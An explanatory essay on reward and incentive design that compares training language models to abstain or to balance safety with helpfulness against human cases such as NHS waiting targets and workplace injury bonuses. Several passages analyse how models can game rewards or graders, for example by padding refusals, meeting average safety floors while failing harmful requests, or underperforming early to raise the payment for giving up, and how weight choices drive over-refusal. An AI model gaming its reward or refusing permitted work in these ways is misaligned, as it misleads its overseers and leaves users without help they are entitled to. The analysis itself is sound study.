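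Many of the abstentions were on puzzles that the model could solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the L = 1 model the same puzzle again each time it abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So "I don't know" often meant that one attempt had gone badly, and a user who took it to mean that the model couldn't solve the puzzle would have given up too soon.

### One reward, very different results

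Models trained with the same rewards behave differently, even though the formula gives every model the same cut-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept L at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". The figures are percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

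| Reward for abstaining | Cut-off | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The top row is what we would expect, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and so does as well as abstaining. The models diverge further down the table, and with a reward of zero, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions and Qwen on 16%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points mean little, but this gap is 62 points.

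Granite's complete collapse at 0.3 would have been hard to spot from the reward alone. Abstaining on everything earns 0.30 per question. If the model had kept answering the fifth of the questions it answered when abstaining earned nothing, it would have earned about 0.32. The difference is small, even though those few right answers were nearly all that made the model useful.

A model's behaviour before training also matters. On open-ended mathematics problems, the original Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, and reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 left that rate at zero. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and Granite almost never produced this one. Jha and colleagues then first taught the model to abstain on problems it had got wrong. After this preparation, a reward of zero led it to abstain on 96% of the problems,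 although the original model had solved nearly half of them. On the medical questions, the same preparation and reward produced only 7% abstention.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, attribute such collapses to how training proceeds. Early on, a model may succeed at a task 10% of the time. If abstaining reliably earns 0.4 and errors earn nothing, abstaining looks better in almost every case, so the model abstains more. Once it abstains nearly always, training produces hardly any successes from which it could learn that trying might earn more. In a maze task with an easily reached safe square, the program ignored the square when the reward for going there was 0.1, and gave up on the maze at every reward they tried from 0.3 upwards.

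Instead of the average reward, their method, GracefulRL, maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where p_S is the chance of a right answer, p_E is the chance of a wrong one, and c is the value of abstaining. The logarithm of p_S falls steeply as right answers become rare, so the pressure to keep trying grows just when ordinary training would lose it.

This changes the cut-off rule. Suppose the model gets a question right with probability s when it tries, and its only choice is how often to try. If s is at least c, it should always try. If s is lower but above zero, the formula is highest when it tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. With c = 0.8, it should attempt a 30% question about 29% of the time, whereas the ordinary rule would have it never try. If no attempt can succeed, it should always abstain. In principle, the method therefore separates impossible questions from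 hard ones, and attempting the hard ones may help the model improve on them. But with c = 0.8, the model can answer each hard question wrongly up to 20% of the time. A question it gets right once in a thousand attempts will also look impossible in any practical sample.

Arora and colleagues trained one model at five values of c at once, with an instruction in each prompt that ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% under the instruction to always attempt an answer to 8.9% under the careful one, and right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The drop in wrong answers looks large partly because the baseline is the same model told to attempt everything. Even so, the result suggests that a model can learn to follow a stated level of caution, as Kalai and colleagues hope.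 Mohamadi and colleagues had less success with a similar idea, because their single model responded only weakly to the penalty in its prompt.

### Paying according to difficulty

Another way to prevent a collapse is to reward abstaining less on easy questions. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1 and estimates difficulty during training. The program samples eight responses to each question and calculates p, the share of attempted answers that are correct. It then adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstaining. The added term is +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded.

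A fixed reward already takes difficulty into account, although they argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance of being correct, and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining therefore already earns 1 − 2p more than answering, and TIAR adds the same amount again. The cut-off stays at 0.5, but TIAR pushes the model harder towards abstaining on hard questions and answering easy ones, which may speed up learning.

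The results fit this reading. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, about what chance would give, and average accuracy barely changed. According to the abstract, TIAR scored best in five of six categories, but the discussion of results lists only one such category for Llama and two for Qwen. Each figure comes from a single training run. The adjustment worked at half and full strength, but at 0.3 of full strength both abstention and accuracy collapsed, so chance may play a large part in the results.

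TIAR can't distinguish an unanswerable question from one on which eight attempts happened to fail. It also rewards abstention more when attempts get worse, so if training damages the model's ability on some topic, the signal will train it to stop trying there. Once all eight responses abstain, p can't be calculated, and nothing trains the model to try again.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, worked with a model that searches Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When they trained it from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained 99.9% of the time. Under the formula, it should have answered any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right, and without the abstention reward it learned to answer 49% of questions correctly. But early in training it could hardly search, and abstaining was easy.

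Before it trains the model, AWA-RL measures the model's success rate p on each question. It then gives a reward of 1 − p^γ for abstaining, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 called courage. Lower values of γ make this reward smaller. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it if the model abstains less often.

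With γ at 0.2, the cut-off is about 0.25 if success rates stay the same. A fixed reward of 0.2 is therefore a sensible comparison for this version, with both applied to a model that had first learned to search from examples.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

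AWA-RL was a modest improvement over the fixed reward. It made almost the same number of errors and kept about four points of right answers that the fixed reward lost.

A weakness of Zhang and colleagues' method is that it relies on initial success rates, which are out of date as soon as the model starts learning. The model receives a reward of 0.45 for abstaining on a question it initially answered correctly 5% of the time or less, even if it has since learned to answer it 40% of the time. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded abstaining on questions that a model had failed 256 times before training. The extra reward lowered their truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attributed to the fixed assessment of what the model knew. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so their method may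 teach more abstention on those subjects.

An employee under such a scheme would have a reason to do badly in the preliminary round, because low scores there raise the payment for giving up later. An ordinary model doesn't plan ahead in this way. The batch correction has a different loophole, because it depends only on how many questions the model abstained on, not which ones.

### Penalising abstention on answerable questions

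Neither of these methods uses information about whether a question has an answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) adds that information to the training data through pairs of mathematics problems in which one version is solvable and the other is not, for example because a variable is undefined. On a solvable problem, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unsolvable problem, the reward is 0.3 for "I don't know", 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing, and 0 for anything else.

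The next table compares the rewards the three methods give for abstaining, with γ at 0.2 and no batch correction in AWA-RL. The scales differ, so the values are best compared within each column.

| Question | Added by TIAR | Paid by AWA-RL | Paid by Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | −0.8 | 0.02 | −1 |
| Right 60% of the time | −0.2 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Right 30% of the time | +0.4 | 0.21 | −1 |
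| Answerable, but the model never succeeds | +1 | 0.45 | −1 |
| No answer exists | +1 | 0.45 | 0.3 or 1 |

Only Abstain-R1 treats the last two rows differently, but this brings back the incentive to guess. If the model can detect that a problem has a solution, a wild guess carries no penalty, while an honest "I don't know" loses a point. This suits a mathematics tutor, which should at least try, better than it suits a medical adviser.

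When the model is unsure whether a problem has a solution, the reward for a good explanation greatly affects when abstaining is the better choice. Suppose the model would solve the problem 30% of the time if a solution exists. If it can say what is missing, abstaining has the higher expected reward once it is about 57% sure that there is no solution, compared with about 81% if it can't.

Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. A model could still game the reward by learning how unsolvable problems in the training data tend to look, or which explanations the grader accepts. Liang and colleagues chose a strict grader for training and a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for the final evaluation. These choices help with the problem of learning what the grader accepts, but not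 with that of learning how unsolvable problems look, because the main test included problems from the same collection as the training data.

### Choosing the cut-off after training

A developer can also leave the decision to abstain out of the reward, for example by training a model to state its confidence and then withholding every answer below a chosen level. But the reward for stating confidence can go wrong too. If it depended only on how well the stated confidence matched the result, a model could get the full reward by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards of this general kind reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions. Training the model to abstain gave better results than thresholding its stated confidence in the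 comparisons by Arora and colleagues, and in those by Mohamadi and colleagues whenever errors carried a penalty.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, instead trained a small separate network to predict, from the model's internal state as it reasons, whether the final answer will be right. Generation stops when the prediction falls below the value of abstaining. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the same cut-off rule, applied at every step rather than once. The developer can move the cut-off without retraining, and the model gets no reward for fooling the predictor.

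On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the predictor stopped it from answering 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler ways of deciding when to stop.

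## Choosing the payment rule

Suppose a clinic has 78 of its 100 patients at a blood pressure target, and its funder pays a £10,000 bonus if at least 80% reach it. The clinic can earn the whole bonus by getting two more patients to the target, or by excluding three who missed it, because 78 out of 97 is 80.4%. Even if the measure is sensible and the exclusion rules are fair, the payment rule, which turns scores into rewards, makes the whole £10,000 depend on two or three patients.

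### Cut-offs and sliding scales

The funder could instead use a sliding scale that pays £250 for each percentage point above 60%, up to £10,000 at 100%. The table shows what a clinic would earn from two more successes under each rule.

| Patients at target now | Bonus at 80% | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| 65 of 100 | £0 | £500 |
| 78 of 100 | £10,000 | £500 |
| 90 of 100 | £0 | £500 |

Excluding three failures would still pay on the sliding scale, but only about £600. The scale also gives the clinics at 65 and 90 a weak reason to keep trying.

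A cut-off has a less abrupt effect when the clinic can't predict its final count. If each of the 100 patients has a 78% chance of being at target on the day they're counted, the clinic has about a 37% chance of reaching 80. Raising each patient's chance to 80% lifts that to about 56%, so the improvement is worth £1,900 on average. But if the clinic can check its count in the last week of the year and call in the right two patients, getting those two to target is again worth the full £10,000.

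Under both rules, the funder pays clinics that change nothing. The clinic at 90 collects £10,000 under the first and £7,500 under the second. Custers, Hurley and colleagues (2008), in *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care*, note that in some bonus schemes most of the money went to providers who had already met the standard. A funder can avoid this by taking money from providers who fall short instead. Custers and colleagues suggest that penalties may also motivate people more than bonuses, since people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, but they found very little evidence comparing the two. For a language model, penalties and bonuses are equivalent, as they were with the rewards for abstaining.

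### Pupils near the pass mark

The American law No Child Left Behind, introduced in 2002, judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Chicago had introduced similar reforms in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that both reforms noticeably raised reading and mathematics scores among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged.

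This is what we would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. An hour of teaching may change the school's figure if the pupil is two marks short, but almost certainly won't if the pupil is thirty marks short. The weakest pupils may also have been harder to help for other reasons, but the same pattern appeared after two separate reforms, which makes it more plausible that teachers were concentrating on pupils near the pass mark.

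The level of the pass mark affects which pupils get the attention. If the mark is low, the attention goes to the weakest pupils, because they are the ones just below it. Schools could instead be paid for every pupil's progress, but progress is the difference between two test results, so luck on either test affects it.

### The four-hour target

England's target for emergency departments has a cut-off for each patient and another for each hospital. Since 2004, hospitals have had to admit, transfer or discharge a set share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. That share was 98% at first and 95% from 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95% in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. At a hospital with 1,000 patients in a week, the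 51st late patient would therefore raise the fine from zero to about $15,300.

The hospital's overall cut-off may have mattered less in practice than the four-hour limit for each patient. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, learned from interviews that hospitals tried every day to get as many patients as possible through within four hours, and did not relax once the week's figure looked safe. Computer screens changed colour as a patient neared the limit.

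The data show a very large spike in departures right at four hours. The target applied to all hospitals, and they kept no systematic records of waiting times before it, so there was no obvious comparison. Gruber and colleagues therefore estimated what the distribution of times would have looked like without the spike. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. Those who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner.

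Doctors met the target partly by admitting more people to the wards. These extra patients used hardly any resources there, so Gruber and colleagues regard the admissions as placeholders that stopped the clock. The admissions still raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

Despite this apparent distortion, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, and the reduction was still 3% after a year. Shorter waits seem to have been the reason. The target cut waiting times by different amounts for patients of different severity, but raised their admissions about equally. Across different levels of ward crowding, its effect on admissions varied but its effect on waiting times was similar. The fall in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, and most of it came from conditions known to benefit from fast treatment.

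The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through before four hours were otherwise like the rest. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, but doctors can see things that the records leave out. Their 2023 published version keeps the figures of 21 minutes and 14%. If they are right, a crude cut-off that doctors partly gamed still saved lives, because waiting was dangerous and some of it was avoidable.

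Hospitals may respond differently when the target is lower. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, England has not met the 95% standard since July 2015. NHS England set an interim target of 76% for 2023/24 and raised it to 78% a year later. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents emergency doctors, argues that such a low target directs staff towards people they can treat and send home, while sick people who need a bed stay on trolleys.

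Some arithmetic supports the doctors. Suppose 22 of every 100 patients need a bed. A hospital can reach 78% by discharging the other 78 on time and leaving all 22 to wait. To reach 95%, it would have to find beds for at least 17 of the 22 within four hours. Once a patient has passed four hours, the target gives the hospital no reason to hurry, because a stay of fourteen hours counts the same as one of four hours and a minute.

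In February 2026, HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, reported how NHS England planned to reach 78% by the end of the financial year. NHS England's board paper named children, patients who did not need admission, and "near miss" breaches as areas to target. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) gives the March figure as 77.1%, slightly below the target but the best since July 2021, in a month with record attendances. The doctors' response, RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026), was less positive, noting that more than 135,000 patients, almost one in ten, had waited twelve hours or longer that month.

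### Prizes and penalties by rank

A funder who doesn't know what level of performance is achievable can pay by rank. In 2024/25, NHS England offered hospital trusts £150 million of capital funding, mostly by rank. One prize went to the ten trusts with the highest share of A&E patients admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours in March 2025, provided that share exceeded 78%. Another went to the ten trusts that had improved most on this measure since the previous March. Other prizes covered the whole year and, for the first time, twelve-hour waits.

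Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025), in *Capital Incentive Schemes*, analysed the results for RCEM. At least six of the trusts that won on four-hour performance had been near the top for two years and hardly changed. Some were women's and children's hospitals, which see a narrower range of patients. Lower down, one trust rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then fell the most steeply. Three trusts that jumped into the top ten in March had dropped out by April.

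Boothman and colleagues suspect gaming, which a prize for a single month encourages. But some of the ten best trusts in March will have been lucky that month, and their performance will tend to drop in April whether or not there is a prize. Boothman and colleagues also warn that the national changes may be within normal variation. Four-hour performance rose by 1.6 points between February and March, but it had risen by 1.9 points between December and January with no apparent link to an incentive.

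Two recommendations are to judge trusts over quarters or years, and to pay for four-hour results only when twelve-hour waits are also under control. NHS England adopted something like the second in March 2026, when it offered shares of £80 million to trusts that got 90% of patients through their major department within four hours and had fewer than 5% waiting twelve hours. A department at the national average for major departments, 64.1%, would have needed to improve by about 26 percentage points, so this prize gave it little reason to try, though a separate prize for improvement may have given it one.

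The United States instead penalises hospitals at the bottom of a ranking. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has applied this rule since October 2014 and sets it out in *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. Each hospital gets a score for harm that patients suffer in its care. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* describes the score as the average of five infection scores and a composite of safety events drawn from billing claims. Hospitals in the worst quarter lose 1% of their Medicare payments. A hospital with $100 million in payments loses $1 million whether it is just inside the worst quarter or the worst in the country. Medicare's penalties for readmissions are more graduated and can reach 3%, according to *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs*.

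Ranking has the advantage of cancelling out changes that affect every hospital equally. If a new laboratory test finds more infections in every hospital, a fixed limit would penalise them all, while their ranks need not change. But for the same reason, if every hospital halved its infections, a quarter of them would still pay the penalty. A hospital that taught its rivals how to prevent infections would also raise its own risk of a penalty.

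Luck matters a great deal when hospitals are similarly safe. If all hospitals were equally safe and chance alone decided each year's ranking, a quarter would pay the penalty each year, and about 68% would have paid at least once after four years. *Measurement matters* cites research that found CMS assigning different scores to hospitals whose performance was statistically the same. It also cites evidence that penalised hospitals had more quality accreditations and did better on other measures, even though the penalty is meant to single out unsafe hospitals. Hospitals that look harder for infections may be penalised because they find more of them.

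It isn't clear that the penalty has made patients safer. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after two kinds of operation that the programme covers with infections after operations it leaves out, and found no significant effect. The data end in September 2015, less than a year after the penalties began, and hospitals had known about them since 2010. The programme will continue in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Virginia Department of Health (2026).

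### Cut-offs and ranks in training

A grader that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" creates a cut-off much like the four-hour one. Suppose the training program samples eight answers to a dangerous question, ranging from a slightly too detailed outline to full instructions, and the grader fails them all. Every answer then gets the same reward, so training does not favour the outline over the instructions. A grader that gave the outline 0.4 and the instructions 0 would at least push the model towards less harmful mistakes.

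Comparing each response with the average for its prompt also makes the reward relative, as a ranking does. It removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty, just as ranking hospitals removes the effect of a bad winter that hits them all. The social harms of ranking, such as colleagues withholding advice from each other, mostly disappear because the competing responses come from one model.

### Combining safety with helpfulness

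Developers usually want answers that are both safe and helpful, so they have to combine a helpfulness score h and a safety score s into one reward, with weight w on safety. For example, if a user asks how thieves start a car without the key, the model could refuse, describe the methods in general terms, or give working instructions.

| Response | h | s | h + ws, w = 1 | h + ws, w = 12 | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
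| Refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 12.2 | 0.200 |
| General description | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 12.1 | 0.665 |
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 4.6 | 0.300 |

With a weighted sum, the instructions win if w is below about 0.46, refusal wins if w is above 10, and the general description wins in between. The upper limit is sensitive to the description's safety score. If the grader gave the description 0.8 for safety instead of 0.95, refusal would win once w exceeded 2.5. A developer who raises w after seeing a few dangerous answers could therefore make the model refuse many borderline requests.

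Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, replaces the fixed weight with a constraint. The developer sets a floor for average safety (equivalently, a limit on average harm), and the training program raises the weight while the model is below the floor and lowers it otherwise. In the example, a floor of 0.9 would let the model give working instructions about 8% of the time and the general description the rest. The weight would settle at 0.46, where the two responses earn the same total reward. With a floor of 0.97, the weight would be 10 and the model would refuse 40% of the time.

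A floor on the average safety score is easier to explain to a regulator than a weight, but a model can meet it while failing on the harmful requests. If nine of every ten training prompts are harmless and score 1.0, the model can give working instructions for every harmful one and still average 0.93. To prevent this, the developer would need separate floors for different kinds of request.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, from 2024, break the safety policy into clauses and score each one. One clause might penalise dangerous detail, and another might penalise a refusal that lectures the user. This gives more precise feedback than a single safety score, because a developer can see which clause a bad answer broke. But someone has to decide how much each clause counts, and each added weight is another that could be set wrong.

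If the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. A perfectly helpful answer that scored zero for safety would get a reward of zero. The general description gets the highest reward in the table, 0.665.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward calculated by multiplying scores together. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a replacement for training in which a model learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. The paper illustrates the problem with the older training using a question about the circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different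 wording made the same request sound suspicious.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples when to give a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it with the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline answer. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safer.

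OpenAI also changed the policy itself. For illegal activity, the test used to be whether the user seemed to be seeking advice on wrongdoing. It became whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model should still refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one on refusals and the other on safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two products that differ in many other ways. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each, and another model graded the answers. The table shows the changes that came with safe-completions, grouped by how the grader classified the user's intent.

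| Intent | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking over o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Unclear | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 | 10 points higher |

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the models were equally safe on these prompts, and helpfulness rose by about half a point. The one small setback in the main test was that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild.

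The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3. A model that learns to add a few suggestions to its refusals will therefore gain a point or two, whether or not anyone wanted the suggestions. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question declines and then recommends standards, datasheets and certified equipment. A licensed technician might find that useful, or might find it no more helpful than a bare refusal.

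The graders also came from the developer and applied the developer's policy. If that policy is wrong about what is safe, a model that has learned it will still look safe. Yuan and colleagues partly answered this concern by having people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without showing them the policy. In the matched pair of models, these reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. This is good evidence that users would prefer the new style, but weaker evidence about safety, since most people can't tell whether a technical answer would help a criminal.

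The experiment doesn't show that multiplying the scores caused the improvement, because the matched models differed in their whole safety training, including the examples they learned from and the kinds of response they could choose. A third model, trained the same way as the one rewarded with the product but using a weighted sum instead, would have isolated the effect of multiplying.

### What a product can still get wrong

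A product still contains a choice of weights. Suppose safety is raised to a power k before the multiplication. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\left(h\,s^{k}\right) = \log h + k\log s$$

so OpenAI's reward is a weighted sum of logarithms in which safety and helpfulness count equally (k = 1). A 10% improvement in helpfulness can make up for roughly a 10% loss of safety, however much is at stake. If the grader gave the car thief's instructions 0.7 for safety instead of 0.3, they would earn 0.70 and beat the general description. With k = 2 they would lose, 0.49 to 0.63. A developer might reasonably want a higher k for biology than for car theft.

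The product in the table also ranks the working instructions (0.3) above the refusal (0.2). This does no harm as long as the general description is among the sampled responses and scores higher than both. But if the model hasn't yet learned to give partial answers, training would push it from refusing towards giving working instructions. The first stage of OpenAI's method is therefore important because it teaches the model to give partial answers before the reward is used to rank its responses. It also helps if the grader gives clearly dangerous answers a zero.

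Zeros cause a different problem, because a curt refusal with no helpfulness earns the same 0 as a complete recipe for a weapon, even though the refusal is the better response. The credit for indirect helpfulness keeps most refusals above zero, but it also encourages the model to pad them.

Finally, the reward applies to one response at a time. A user could ask for the general description, then for a little more detail about each step in turn, perhaps in separate conversations. Each answer might deserve its safety score of 0.95 even if together they amounted to the working instructions.

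## Deciding who or what produces the score

Every payment rule needs a score, and the people being paid often supply the records used to calculate it. Suppose an employer promises each of 20 warehouse workers $500 if the crew has no recorded injury this quarter. If a worker sprains his wrist on the last day, he can report it, which costs him $500 and his workmates $9,500 in total, or he can strap it up at home. A bonus that fell gradually as injuries rose would reduce the loss, but the employer would still learn of the sprain only if he reported it.

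### Bonuses for a low injury count

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined such bonuses in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Rate-based programmes reward workers for having few recorded injuries and illnesses, while behaviour-based programmes reward them for actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. GAO estimated from a national survey that 22% of American manufacturers had a rate-based programme in 2010 and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Among manufacturers with 250 or more workers, 45% had a rate-based programme.

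Employers have their own reasons to want few recorded injuries. Many insurers use injury rates to set premiums, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, uses them to choose which sites to inspect. Some customers also ask for a manufacturer's rates before they sign a contract. Of the manufacturers whose customers had asked, 38% had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of those whose customers had not. So an employer may be reluctant to look for unreported injuries.

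A falling count is therefore hard to interpret. If a site has ten injuries a year and workers report 80% of them, the log shows eight. Suppose a bonus makes people careful enough to avoid one injury but also cuts reporting to 60%. The log now shows between five and six, a fall of about a third, although injuries have fallen by only a tenth. Nobody investigates the three or four injuries missing from the log, so their causes are probably still there.

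Researchers have seldom measured how much bonuses reduce injury reporting. GAO found six studies from 2001 to 2011 that evaluated incentive programmes. Only two looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. But one concerned behaviour-based programmes, which give workers little reason to stay silent. The other, on rate-based programmes, asked nurses how often people in their workplaces reported injuries. Nurses may not know about injuries that their colleagues kept to themselves, so the second study is weak evidence that the bonuses were harmless.

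GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought rate-based programmes might discourage reporting. They were most worried about cases where injuries are minor or easy to hide, rewards are large, or a whole team loses its bonus over one injury. A study of a different policy, drug testing after workplace incidents, also found evidence that it discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries they could easily hide.

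The obvious check is to compare the log with workers' medical records, which OSHA's inspectors can get but researchers usually can't. In 2009 OSHA began a series of audits in which inspectors compared the two and interviewed workers, managers and first-aid staff. It later set a goal of about 350 sites over two years. The sites were not a representative sample, so the audits can't establish how much under-reporting the bonuses cause nationally. They would also tend to miss a worker who never saw a doctor or nurse. A simpler warning sign would be a fall in recorded sprains and cuts with no change in fractures, which are much harder to hide.

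In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. This doesn't establish that the bonuses kept anyone from reporting a problem, let alone that they caused the explosion. But a count of everyday injuries is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, even if workers report every injury. The reports that workers were afraid to make might have been a better guide to that risk.

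### Paying for reports and precautions

The warehouse employer could instead pay $50 for each hazard or near miss that a worker reports, so that staying silent earns nothing. Workers can abuse this scheme too, for example by reporting trivial hazards or reporting one loose railing three times, but a supervisor can inspect a reported hazard, which isn't possible with an injury that a worker hides.

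Rewards for precautions, such as wearing protective gear, have the same advantage as long as someone other than the worker observes them. A checklist that workers fill in themselves brings back the original problem. Precautions are also process measures, though, and a worker who wears goggles all day can still fall off a ladder.

A little evidence suggests that the choice of reward matters. One study in GAO's review, by Hinze in 2002, found lower injury rates with behaviour-based programmes and no effect with rate-based ones. Two later studies also found lower injury rates, but they analysed the two types of programme together. All of these studies had weaknesses that prevent generalising. Still, a fall in recorded injuries is more credible when no one earned a bonus for it.

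An employer who pays for reports can't also use the number of reports to measure danger. If near-miss reports rise from 20 a month to 60, people are probably speaking up more. A manager whose bonus depends on few near misses has a reason to discourage reporting.

### What the regulator allows

Since 1982 OSHA has run the Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise sites with exemplary safety systems and exempt them from routine inspections. In June 2011 it banned participating sites from offering bonuses based on injury rates. GAO notes in its follow-up that OSHA adopted the same policy in 2013 for a similar scheme aimed at smaller employers.

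OSHA is more permissive towards employers in general. A 2016 rule forbids them to retaliate against workers who report injuries, and Stille (2018) explained in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* how the agency applies it to bonuses. Employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards and near misses. They may also run rate-based programmes if these don't discourage reporting. They can even withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if they have taken adequate precautions to ensure workers feel free to report.

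Telling workers they won't face retaliation may not be enough, particularly when the reward is large. Stille suggests adding a reward for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, or an accurate way to evaluate workers' willingness to report. Evaluating willingness would probably be the most useful, because without it an employer can't tell whether a quarter with no recorded injuries was safe or had injuries that went unreported. It is also the hardest to do, since workers who are afraid to report an injury may also be afraid to say so.

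OSHA itself still rewards low injury counts. According to OSHA's *VPP Application Instructions for the Site-Based Way to Participate*, a site qualifies for Star status only if two injury rates, each calculated over three years, are below its industry's average for at least one of the three most recent years. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) adds an "Elite" distinction for sites with at least 15 consecutive years of Star status. The manager of a site with fourteen such years could miss that distinction because of a few extra entries in the injury log. The incentive is weaker than a cash bonus for an empty log, because OSHA also sends a team to evaluate each site and the injury rates are only one requirement among many.

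### Empty records and altered ones

Records can also improve because people really do what the record describes, but without the result the payer hoped for. In a randomised trial at about 40 clinics of a large American medical group, published in 2003, Roski and colleagues tested bonuses for helping patients stop smoking. Clinics that could earn a bonus increased their recording of whether patients smoked by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in the control group. Neither advice to quit nor the share of patients who quit clearly improved relative to the control group.

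The new entries may have been accurate. Roski and colleagues found the gap because they measured advice and quitting separately from the recording of smoking status. A funder who looked only at the recording would have concluded that the bonus worked.

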